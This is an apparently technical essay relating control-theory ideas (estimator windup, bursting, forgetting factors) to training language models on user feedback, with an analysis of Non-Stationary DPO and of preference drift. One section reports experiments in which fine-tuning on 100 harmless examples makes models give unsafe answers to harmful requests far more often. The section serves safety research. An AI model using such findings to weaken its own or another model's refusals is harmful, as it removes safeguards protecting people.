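Anderson found bursting in several algorithms. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, argues that bursting comes from trying to fit recent data as closely as possible, and that changing the form of the algorithm doesn't remove it. The proof covers any algorithm that adapts at a finite speed and finds the right parameters when given clean, persistently exciting data.

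In a one-parameter example, the true parameter is 1, inputs can be as large as 1, and a disturbance can add at most 0.01 to any output. For a long period, no input is larger than 0.005, and the disturbance always equals twice the input, which keeps it within its limit. Every output is then three times its input. These data are identical to clean data from a process whose parameter is 3, so any algorithm that learns correctly from clean data must converge on 3. Then an input of 1 arrives. The algorithm predicts 3, but the true output is about 1, so the error is about 2, or 200 times the largest possible disturbance. Halving the disturbance limit doesn't reduce the worst error, because halving the small inputs as well would produce the same wrong estimate. The worst error depends on how large the inputs can become and how far apart the possible parameter values are.

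This is a worst-case result, because Tsakalis chooses a disturbance that follows the inputs perfectly, whereas independent noise would tend to average out. The proof shows that bursts are possible for every algorithm in this class when excitation is weak, but not how often they would occur in practice. The result applies unless an algorithm lacks one of the assumed properties, for instance because it ignores small errors.

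Tsakalis also simulated a complete adaptive controller, which used a gradient method without a forgetting factor. The output's rate of change equalled the control plus a disturbance of at most 0.5. The correct control was the reference signal minus the output, so the correct settings, which multiply those two signals, were (1, −1). For the first 85 time units of each cycle, the reference was a pair of small sine waves and the disturbance was −5 times the output. Under those conditions the settings (1, 4) give exactly the desired response, since 4 − 5 = −1, and the estimates moved close to them. For the next 15 time units, Tsakalis removed the disturbance and applied a larger reference. With settings of (1, 4) and no disturbance to offset them, a deviation grows about 55-fold per time unit until the estimator corrects the settings. Large bursts appeared at the start of each of these intervals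 and did not fade as the cycles repeated.

A second proof in the same paper requires only that the true parameters change slowly, without any disturbance. While a direction receives no data, the true parameter in that direction can move any distance within its possible range without causing a prediction error. Tsakalis describes the estimator as "blind" to this movement. When data in that direction return, the error appears all at once.

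In the two-direction example, this would happen if opinion about dangerous requests shifted during the 500 steps without a vote on them. The next vote would reflect a real change, and the estimator's high sensitivity would help it catch up. If opinion had stayed the same and the vote was a mistake, the same sensitivity would cause the damage calculated above. One vote isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and changing λ doesn't provide the missing votes.

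## How far does the control theory carry over to language models?

Whether the theorems on linear estimators correctly predict a language model's behavior depends on the training algorithm and on how much of the network it changes. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (Peng and Vidal, 2025) matches the main methods of adaptive filtering, the branch of signal processing that uses RLS, to methods for training neural networks on one task after another.

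| Adaptive filter | What it keeps of the past | Counterpart in continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Least mean squares (LMS) | Only the current estimate | Stochastic gradient descent |
| Affine projection | The estimate and a few recent samples | Replay |
| Recursive least squares | The estimate and the matrix P | Regularisation, a penalty for leaving the earlier solution |
| Kalman filter | The same, plus a model of how the target moves | Linear classifiers on a pretrained network's features |

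For linear models, some of these pairs are the same algorithm. Peng and Vidal describe three ways to extend them to deep networks: approximate the network with a linear function near its current weights, apply the method layer by layer, or train only a linear layer on top of fixed features. The theory still holds in full for the third. The first two can work well in practice, but Peng and Vidal note that guarantees for the original nonlinear problem remain hard to derive.

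### Where the match is exact

A reward model can be linear even when the language model isn't. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, remove a language model's last layer and treat the rest as a fixed function that turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features φ(x, a). The reward is φ(x, a)·θ, and training changes only θ. A comparison of answers a and b then has the inputs z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b), and it adds

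σ(z·θ) · (1 − σ(z·θ)) · z z^T

to an information matrix that scales later corrections, much as P^(−1) does in RLS. Li and colleagues use no forgetting factor, so this matrix never shrinks and windup can't occur. If a developer multiplied it by λ at each step to favour recent votes, the recursion would have the same form as in RLS, and directions without votes would wind up in the same way. That is a derivation from the formulas, which Li and colleagues do not discuss.

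The factor in front of z z^T has no counterpart in ordinary RLS. It is 0.25 when two answers have equal rewards and 0.0066 when the rewards differ by 5, a gap at which 99.3% of voters would choose the same answer. A vote on a question that one-sided carries about 1/38 as much information as a vote on an even one. So if nearly everyone agrees that a model should refuse some request, votes on that request add little information even when they arrive regularly.

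The match also holds for log-linear policies, which Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse. These have the form

π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp(θ·φ(x, a)).

The log-ratios in the DPO loss then reduce to θ·z, and DPO becomes a logistic regression with known inputs. Kim and colleagues assume that the best policy's answers vary by at least some minimum amount in every feature direction. This condition resembles the lower bound in persistent excitation, but it is an average over one policy's answers and does not require information to arrive within every window. They also assume that users' preferences stay fixed.

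In a deep network, the gradients of the output take the place of φ, and they change as the weights change. Each vote gives information about only one direction, so a window must contain at least as many votes as there are directions. A model with 8 billion parameters would need at least 8 billion votes, or twenty days of Tab's traffic if every request produced one. Its matrix P would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries, while the matrix for a linear reward on 4,096 features has about 17 million, which an ordinary computer can store. Literal persistent excitation is therefore a practical condition for a linear reward but not for a whole language model.

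### Windup without a P matrix

Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by a fixed learning rate times the gradient. It has no P, so its sensitivity doesn't grow while data are missing. In the two-direction example, with a learning rate of 0.01, a stray vote on dangerous requests would lower the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.94 whether it came after five or five thousand steps without data on such requests.

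The price is slow learning about rare requests. For LMS with noise-free, independent samples of unit length, Peng and Vidal give a bound on the expected squared error that shrinks at each step by the factor

1 − γ(2 − γ) · μ,

where γ is the step size and μ is the average information per sample in the direction that receives least. If one sample in 10,000 concerns dangerous requests and the rest are unrelated, μ is 0.0001. Even at the best step size, γ = 1, the bound takes about 6,900 samples to halve.

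Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it, and Adam has a limited form of windup. For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients, with forgetting factor β1, and a running average v of their squares, with forgetting factor β2. The step is the learning rate times m/√v. If the gradients stop, v decays, so the next gradient moves the parameter further.

The figures for Adam below follow from its formulas, with the common settings β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. Suppose a parameter has been receiving gradients of size 1 with random signs, so that v is about 1 and m averages zero. A new gradient then contributes 0.1 learning rates to the next step. After 5,000 steps of zero gradient, v has fallen to 0.0067. A new gradient of size 1 raises it to 0.0077, and the parameter moves 0.1/√0.0077, or about 1.1 learning rates, which is eleven times as far as before the gap.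 For RLS, a gap of the same length relative to its memory raised the effect of one vote 61-fold. Adam's sensitivity grows less because Adam divides by the square root of v.

A bound in *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, implies that the first nonzero gradient after a run of zero gradients can't move the parameter more than 3.2 learning rates, however long the run. But m keeps part of that gradient, so Adam continues to update the parameter between nonzero gradients, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out. In the example, one isolated gradient eventually moves the parameter about 11 learning rates, compared with 1 without the preceding run of zeros. If more gradients of the same sign follow, single steps peak at about 5.4 learning rates. The largest single step that any sequence of gradients can produce works out at 7.3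 learning rates, which is below the limit of 10 that *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) proves by a simpler argument.

In practice the effect is probably smaller still. Weights rarely go without any gradient, because most contribute to almost every answer, so ordinary requests keep v from decaying. The embedding of a rare word is an exception, since it receives no gradient from text in which the word doesn't appear. Developers also often start a training run with a fresh optimiser, which discards any decayed v. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that many recent language-model studies set β2 to 0.95 or lower. At β2 = 0.95, no step can exceed about 1.2 times the learning rate.

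Bai and colleagues also measured something close to windup followed by a burst. They trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on a synthetic reasoning task and saw seven sudden jumps in the loss. Before each jump, v for some groups of parameters shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β2, which means new gradients were adding almost nothing to v. The steps eventually became too large for the curvature of the loss, and the loss rose sharply. The large gradients that followed raised v again, and training recovered. A 187-million-parameter model had similar spikes, but fewer when β2 was lower. But the gradients had shrunk because the model was learning its task, not because a topic had disappeared from the data. Bai and colleagues measured training loss, so their results don't show that this mechanism changes a model's values.

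### Interference

The bigger problem in a deep network is that training on common requests changes the weights that also govern rare ones. In the two-direction example, a vote on tone leaves the refusal score alone. In a language model, the two behaviours share weights. If g_A is the gradient from a common request and η the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the loss on a rare request B by approximately

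−η · g_A·g_B + (η²/2) · g_A^T H_B g_A,

where g_B is the gradient of B's loss and H_B the matrix of its curvatures. The first term helps B if the two gradients agree and harms it if they conflict. If the model already handles B as well as it can, g_B is zero and the second term remains. Any movement along a direction to which B is sensitive then makes B worse. Researchers call this interference, and when it destroys an earlier skill they call the result catastrophic forgetting. Unlike windup, interference can change B's behaviour without any vote on it.

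Training on a new task can move a model's weights along B's few sensitive directions much more than a random step would. In a space of millions of dimensions, a random step would hardly move them along those directions at all. Peng, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025). They trained networks on one task and then on another, with no protection for the first. Nearly 10% of the change in the weights lay along the 0.06% of directions to which the old task was most sensitive. This alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. Because of it, training caused about a thousand times as much forgetting as a random change of the same size would.

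Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to training on the old task, which leaves weight matrices that pass signals mainly along a few directions. The new task's gradients pass through the same matrices and end up in the same small subspace. Their proof covers simplified networks made of linear layers. The strong alignment appears only with two or more layers, so theories of a single linear layer don't account for it. The experiments used classification tasks, so extending the result to training on user feedback is an inference.

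### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Experiments on language models show that refusals can disappear quickly under unrelated training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful requests and no refusals. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to a benchmark of harmful requests. Training on 100 examples in batches of 20, with five passes through the data, took only 25 updates.

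They also tested LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The table gives results for the released models and for versions first trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples.

| Model | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 100, LoRA | After 5,000, LoRA | MMLU before and after 100 |
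|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6%, 55.0% |
| Llama, extra safety | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.1%, 47.2% |
| Qwen, released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3%, 69.7% |
| Qwen, extra safety | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 73.7%, 68.7% |

In recursive least squares without forgetting, 10,000 earlier observations about refusals would make the estimate very hard to change. In the language model, they did little to protect refusals from training on 100 examples about other things. The number of past examples is therefore a poor guide to how easily further training can change a deep network's behaviour.

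The training was harsh, which limits what the Llama results show. The released Llama model lost almost 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples, and after 5,000 examples with full fine-tuning it scored 28%, close to guessing. Qwen provides clearer evidence because it lost under 5 points while its unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64%. Guo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on two fairly small models and did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is an open question whether smaller, on-policy updates from user feedback would do comparable damage.

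Researchers disagree about why refusals are so fragile. One explanation is that some harmless examples have gradients that conflict with safety training, which corresponds to the first term in the formula above. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples with the least conflict. With one selection method, unsafe answers from the released Llama model fell from 76% to 53%, so conflict explains only part of the damage. The second term could account for the rest, but the experiment did not measure it.

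*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations. Safety training may affect mainly the first few words of an answer, or only a small share of the parameters. Fine-tuning may also return a model towards its pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used so much more data. If that last explanation is right, a forgetting factor misrepresents this failure, because the oldest data would be regaining influence.

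The ability to refuse survived the training, at least in these models. Guo and colleagues copied the internal state of the safe Llama model's final layer into the damaged model as it began its answer, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. After the 100-example runs, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. So a behaviour that 25 updates can break may also take little training to restore, provided someone notices the failure and supplies examples. The loss on the new data doesn't reveal the failure, because it measures only the harmless task.

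### Which training stage moves a model's values?

A model's behaviour expresses other values besides refusing harmful requests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, during post-training. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked each saved version 550 questions, five times each. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

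Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Neither dataset was built to teach views on immigration.

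Preference training on two standard datasets had a much smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, although the largest shift they list, on climate change, was 27 points. They attribute the small effect to the data, since the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style and seldom in the position they took. In the linear model, this means z was close to zero in the direction representing position, so the votes carried little information about position.

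To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a method without a reference model, raised it by 15. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty, left it unchanged, though a weaker penalty allowed more drift. The effect therefore depended on the algorithm as well as on which answers were preferred.

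These results suggest that a round of supervised training on answers users liked is more likely to shift a model's values than a round of preference training strongly anchored to a reference model. But Bhatia and colleagues ran a single preference stage from a fixed reference model, so they did not test whether small shifts accumulate over many rounds when the reference model also changes.

### Votes that vanish with the behaviour

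A language model trained on its own answers can also stop getting evidence about a kind of answer, because users vote only on answers they see. If the model gives that kind of answer with probability p, and users compare two answers drawn independently, exactly one is of that kind with probability 2p(1−p). At p = 0.5, this is half of all comparisons. From that starting point, under the exact KL solution, a reward disadvantage of 1 with β = 0.1 cuts the odds of that kind of answer by a factor of 22,000, which leaves only about one such comparison in 11,000.

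A product with a million comparisons a day would still collect about 90 informative ones a day. But if the behaviour matters only for one request in 10,000, the developer would wait about 110 days for a single informative comparison. If users changed their minds during that time, the developer would have almost no votes reflecting the change. Explicit recency weighting would make this worse, because the votes from before the behaviour disappeared would also count for less and less.

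An adaptive controller that works well also receives little new information, but disturbances eventually reveal a bad estimate. But if a language model never gives a particular answer, no one can complain about that answer. Kim and colleagues describe a theoretical example from earlier work in which the initial policy is so skewed that it is unlikely to produce the best answer even once.

However, Kim and colleagues also prove that, for log-linear policies and fixed preferences, the error of on-policy DPO shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds if each round collects enough comparisons. Each round moves the policy towards the best one, and the new policy's answers make the next round more informative. On-policy training can therefore correct itself, but the number of comparisons needed per round can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the best one.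 The proof doesn't cover preferences that change after the model has stopped producing an answer. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that chooses which answers to compare so that the data cover every feature direction, much as control engineers add test signals.

A direction can also lack feedback because the reward doesn't depend on it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models that write out their reasoning before answering and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. They prove that the language of the reasoning can then move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward, whereas supervised training on written reasoning sets a finite limit. The theorem doesn't predict how far a given model will drift. In their experiments, separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data developed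 different ways of writing.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply persistent excitation to training language models on human feedback. The nearest work concerns simpler learners. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) uses the condition for a linear system that learns from the results of its own actions. The paper's definition requires enough information on average over all the data so far, which is weaker than requiring it in every window, because a direction could receive data half the time and still go without it for longer and longer stretches.

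*Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control* (2021) notes that engineers controlling a physical system typically can't guarantee persistent excitation in advance or verify it during operation. It therefore uses a model of the system to calculate what would happen in states the system hasn't visited. A developer can similarly make a language model write the kinds of answers it has stopped giving, but people still have to judge them.

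## When does weighting recent feedback follow a real change in preferences?

Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO), by Son and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to put a forgetting factor into preference training. They support it with a proof for log-linear policies and experiments on a language model. In both, discounting old comparisons works when preferences have changed permanently and the newest labels are correct. It is less clear how often real feedback meets those conditions. Son and colleagues simulated all the drift they studied, and the little evidence from votes with real dates suggests that people's choices between two answers drift much less than their standards for an acceptable answer.

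### A preference model that includes time

NS-DPO starts from a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on the time step t:

P(a preferred to b at step t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)).

NS-DPO trains a model to suit preferences at the present step, T. Its loss is the DPO loss with the term for each comparison from step t multiplied by the discount γ^(T−t−1). It fits a single reward function, the present one, to every comparison, so it treats an old comparison as weaker evidence about today's preferences. The method doesn't extrapolate trends. If the share of users who prefer short answers rises from 50% to 55% to 60%, NS-DPO in effect averages these figures, with most weight on the last, so its estimate is below 60%.

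### How much forgetting does the theory recommend?

The proof limits how far preferences can move in total. If θ_t stands for the parameters of the best policy at step t, the limit is

‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B,

where B is the variation budget. Preferences can use up the budget in one jump or in many small steps. Because B counts distance travelled, a fad that moves preferences one unit away and back again uses two units, although it leaves them where they started.

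For d parameters, Son and colleagues recommend

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)),

which gives an effective memory of √(dT/B) steps. In their synthetic test, which has 8 parameters and 100 steps, the preferences travel a distance of about 3.14. The formula then gives γ = 0.94 and a memory of 16 steps. Four times as much drift would halve the memory. With 4,096 parameters and the same budget, the memory would be about 360 steps, longer than the whole dataset, because every extra parameter adds to the cost of noise.

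The proof bounds the regret, which is the gap in expected reward, under present preferences, between the best policy and the trained one. With the recommended γ and n comparisons, the regret is with high probability at most of order

d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons, whereas under fixed preferences standard methods have a bound that halves with four times as many.

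The full bound has a noise term and a lag term, which trade off as they do in the running average. With the recommended γ, the noise term is of order (dB/n)^(1/4) and the lag term is of order d(B/n)^(1/2). The proof assumes a limited number of comparisons per step, so n grows only as time passes. If preferences drift at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to n and neither term shrinks. A longer history therefore improves the guarantee only if the drift slows or stops.

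The formula also requires the developer to know B, the distance travelled by unobserved parameters. Son and colleagues did not use the formula in their language-model experiments. They set γ to 0.95 for two of the datasets and used a different rule for the third.

### Coverage as persistent excitation

Two assumptions in the proof together serve the same purpose as persistent excitation. Feature coverage requires the reference model's answers to vary in every feature direction. Temporal coverage requires every time step to have a minimum number of comparisons. If those comparisons use answers sampled randomly from the reference model, they provide information about every direction in every period. Without random sampling, a time step could have enough comparisons but all of them could be about tone.

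The analysis uses a discounted information matrix much like the one in recursive least squares, but adds a small constant in every direction. This constant comes from a penalty on large parameters and prevents unlimited windup.

Thin coverage weakens the guarantee even when the assumptions hold. The regret bound contains a factor of √κ, where κ is the largest variation any allowed policy shows in any direction, divided by the smallest variation the reference model's answers show in any direction. If those answers vary 10,000 times less in how they treat dangerous requests than in tone, the bound is at least 100 times as large as with equal variation.

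The proof is for a fixed dataset, so it doesn't address the loss of coverage that occurs when a deployed model stops giving a certain kind of answer.

### Experiments with simulated drift

In the synthetic test, preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated by 90 degrees over the next 33, and then stayed fixed until the end. Each step supplied 20 comparisons. Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO ranked over 80% of the test pairs correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, but above 0.97 it began to resemble ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which uses only the latest steps. A window of 33 steps eventually did about as well as NS-DPO, but the sliding window's results depended more on its size than NS-DPO's did on γ.

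For the other tests, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA. They measured reward accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the trained model's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer. Guessing would score 50%.

One dataset used survey questions about global issues. The labels followed American opinion for the first third of the time steps, shifted gradually over the next third, and followed German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion for the rest. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while the methods without discounting scored about 55%. Including the time step in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Son and colleagues kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the United States and the other country, so the simulated shift was larger than the average difference in opinion.

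The test of a sudden change used 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and candidate answers. One reward model labeled the comparisons before the switch, and another labeled those after it. NS-DPO's lead reached 20 points when the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods scored about the same.

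The weights largely explain this result. The table shows what share of the data, and of the total weight at γ = 0.95, came after the switch. Son and colleagues did not test a switch at step 91.

| Step of the switch | Share of comparisons | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |
| 91 | 10% | 40% |

If the switch reverses every label, a model trained on the data tends to learn whichever labels have more total weight. When the switch comes at step 66 or 81, ordinary DPO therefore learns the old preferences, while NS-DPO learns the new ones. With a switch at step 91, the old labels would outweigh the new ones even after discounting, so NS-DPO would probably learn the old preferences too.

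The third dataset had 15,000 comparisons, with labels that changed from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones. NS-DPO did better than ordinary DPO, and its lead grew as the switch moved closer to the present. When the change was gradual, it led by more than 10 points, though its score depended on γ. (The printed formula for the gradual change runs its middle third backwards, from safety to helpfulness, which is probably a misprint.)

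When preferences did not drift, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. Giving older comparisons less weight still adds noise. At γ = 0.95, a weighted average of 10,000 comparisons is about as noisy as a plain average of 3,900. NS-DPO's matching performance suggests that 3,900 comparisons were enough for this task.

### What did the experiments test?

In every experiment, the test labels came from the same source as the newest training labels. The newest labels were therefore correct by construction, and a method that favoured them was bound to do well if preferences had changed enough. No dataset ended with a fad or a burst of votes from an unusual group.

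The experiments also tested recovery after a change in preferences more than tracking during one. In the synthetic test, preferences stopped changing 34 steps before the end. With γ = 0.97, about two thirds of the weight falls on those 34 steps, and with γ = 0.99, less than half does. This probably explains why so many values of γ worked and why performance fell off above 0.97. If preferences had still been changing at the last step, the choice of γ would have mattered more.

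For the helpfulness and safety data, Son and colleagues set γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − s), where s is the step at which preferences switch. If s = 51, then γ = 0.906 and the old labels keep about 1% of the weight. But the rule requires knowing when preferences changed, and a developer who knew that could drop the older data.

Nothing in the objective favours safety over helpfulness. If the labels had changed from safety to helpfulness, the same loss would have moved the model the other way, and this would have counted as success by the same measure. Son and colleagues point out that rewarding helpfulness can lead to unsafe answers, for example when someone asks how best to rob a store. High reward accuracy therefore shows that a model has followed the newest labels, whether or not the change was an improvement. Reward accuracy also measures how the model ranks answers it is given, which is only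 indirect evidence of what it would write.

### Discounting in bandit problems

The theory of discounting old rewards in bandit problems is older than preference training. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two methods for rewards that change abruptly at unknown times. Discounted UCB averages each option's past rewards with weights that shrink by a factor γ per step, and sliding-window UCB averages only the rewards from the last τ steps. Both methods add an uncertainty bonus to each option's average and pick the option with the highest total.

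If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and change Υ times in T steps, the recommended settings are

γ = 1 − (1/4)·√(Υ/T) and τ = 2·√(T·log(T)/Υ).

Total regret is then of order √(ΥT), up to logarithmic factors. Garivier and Moulines also prove that no method can guarantee regret below order √T once rewards can change. The formula for γ makes the effective memory four times the square root of the average gap between changes. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) applied the formula to 20 changes in 500 steps, which gives γ = 0.95, and to 10 changes in 2,500 steps, which gives γ = 0.984. The average gap is ten times as long in the second case, but the memory rises only from 20 steps to 63. As with the variation budget, using the formula requires knowing the amount of change in advance.

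One of Garivier and Moulines's simulations resembles a fad. The option that was normally the best of three succeeded half the time. Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, another option's success rate rose from 40% to 90%, and then it fell back. Standard UCB, which gives old rewards the same weight as new ones, switched to the improved option quickly but took very long to leave it. An average of 2,000 rewards at 0.9 falls to 0.5 only after another 8,000 at 0.4. The two methods that discount or discard old rewards returned to the best option much sooner. Discounting helps a system recover from a fad, though it also makes the system follow the fad more closely while it lasts. Following the fad is right in a bandit problem because the higher rewards are real.

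Bandit methods such as discounted UCB also collect new data about options they have stopped choosing, whereas NS-DPO learns from a fixed dataset and can't request new comparisons. As discounted UCB's evidence about an unchosen option fades, the option's uncertainty bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again. Garivier and Moulines prove that this exploration is necessary, because a method that seldom tries an option can miss an improvement in it for a long time.

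### Votes with real dates

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a discounted preference loss on votes with their real dates. But some recent work examines whether preferences have drifted at all. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can choose one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study covers May 2023 to August 2024 and includes only pairs of models whose versions did not change.

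For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. It also rose among voters whom the study could follow over time. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share held steady through 2024, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13).

This suggests that the case for discounting older feedback depends on the kind of feedback. Labels that record whether an answer was acceptable went out of date quickly, by about 21 points a year. Comparisons, which DPO and NS-DPO use, showed no overall drift in 2024. However, the figure for comparisons combines all pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out. It also measures only which model people preferred, so their taste for warmth, brevity or caution could have changed without affecting it.

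Even when labels drift, discounting old ones may not be the best remedy. Two other methods correct for a changing standard without giving old labels less weight. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from votes on other models and subtracted it from the votes on a given model. Across 18 models, this cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains agents on people's real-time scores by turning them into comparisons within short windows, in which each person's standard is roughly constant. If someone's scores for equally good behaviour fall from 7 to 5 over an hour, comparisons within each window remain valid.

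Comparisons can also change because people are inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same case came up again, participants changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case. For the 153 participants who were less consistent than the median on two measures, preference models were usually less accurate the longer ago they had been trained. This trend was statistically significant in three of four tests, and it was weaker for the other participants. Keswani and colleagues did not test discounting older answers, but they argue that it suits legitimate changes of mind and that random changes call for methods robust to noise. If a person's answers vary without a trend, discounting the older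 ones throws away data that would have averaged out the noise.

Old feedback can also go out of date because the model has improved. *StalePO* (2026) studies translation systems that learn from human corrections to an earlier model's output. The corrected translations are typically worse than the current model's translations on most aspects of quality, but still better on the few aspects where the current model is weak. Discounting the corrections by age would also reduce the influence of their useful parts.

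Users' requests change too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta rebuilds part of the training data for its social chat models from the latest user traffic at each update. A reward model then selects the best of several new answers to each prompt. The developer can therefore keep the prompts recent without discounting older judgements about which answers are better.

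### When does discounting help?

Whether recency weighting helps depends on how large the change is and how long ago it happened, as a calculation for a single linear estimate shows. Suppose a developer has 10,000 yes-or-no votes on whether users prefer short answers, the last 2,000 of them cast after a lasting change in preferences. Discounting with an effective memory of 500 votes gives a smaller mean squared error than equal weighting if the change was larger than about 1.9 percentage points. For smaller changes, the added noise outweighs the benefit. If only the last 100 votes came after the change, the threshold rises to 2.7 points, and the discounted average still misses 82% of the change.

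Discounting is therefore most useful when a change is large compared with the noise and has already lasted longer than the effective memory. New comparisons also have to keep arriving, both on the question where preferences changed and on other questions that matter, or the model will lose old information without replacing it. The developer needs a rough idea of how fast preferences move, because the variation budget and the bandit formulas both take this as an input. The newest votes also have to reflect lasting preferences of the people the model is meant to serve, which no value of γ can ensure.

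## Can a real change of preference be told from a fad, a new audience or the model's own influence?

Suppose thousands of a chatbot's users vote on its answers, and the share who vote for short ones rises from 50% to 60%. That rise is too large to be noise, but it could have any of four causes. People may have changed their minds for good, or they may be following a passing fad. Different people may be voting. Or the model may have changed its users' views, for instance by giving short answers until users got used to them. A method that weights votes only by date, such as Non-Stationary DPO, responds to all four in the same way.

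### One series of votes, four causes

Suppose 70% of people who use the chatbot on a phone prefer short answers, compared with 30% of people who use it at a desk. At first, each group casts 500 votes. Then the company releases a phone app, and the number of phone votes triples.

| | Phone votes for short answers | Desktop votes for short answers | All votes for short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 350 of 500 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
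| After the app | 1,050 of 1,500 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |

No one changed their mind or left. The total can even move in the opposite direction from opinion within the groups. If support had fallen by four points in each group, to 66% and 26%, the total would still have risen to 56%.

The mix of voters can also change while the users stay the same, because most users never vote. Imagine two equally large camps that each rate 2% of the answers they read. If the camp that likes short answers starts rating 3%, its share of the votes rises from 50% to 60%. A hostile group that votes as a bloc has the same kind of effect. Similarly, *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) notes that election polls swing during campaigns, yet people who have switched sides are hard to find. It investigates this with a large panel study run on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of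 the 2012 US presidential race.

More votes of the same kind don't reveal the cause. If each vote comes from a different, randomly drawn voter, and each of the four causes would raise the chance of a vote for short answers from 50% to 60%, then any record of votes is equally probable under all four. No statistical method can therefore identify the cause from that record alone. A fad can be distinguished from a lasting change only once it ends.

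The right remedy depends on what caused the change. In the phone example, the old votes are still accurate for each group. A developer who knows which group each voter belongs to can keep all the votes and weight the groups by their present size, or give each group the answers it prefers. Discounting the old votes also moves the estimate to 60%, but it throws away good data.

### Which extra data would separate the causes?

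A developer could recruit a stable panel, a fixed set of people who rate answers before the change, after it, and again three months later. Half of them, chosen at random, would stay on the old model. If only one cause were at work, the share preferring short answers would be as follows:

| Cause | All votes now | Panel on new model, now | Panel on old model, now | Panel on new model, three months later |
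|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change of mind | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fad | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| New audience | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model's influence | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% if the influence lasts |

Each row is different, so the developer can identify the cause by using these measurements together. If several causes are at work, the measurements would help the developer estimate how much each contributes. To detect a ten-point difference between the two halves of the panel with 80% power, the developer would need about 390 people in each half. A two-point difference would need about 9,800 in each half.

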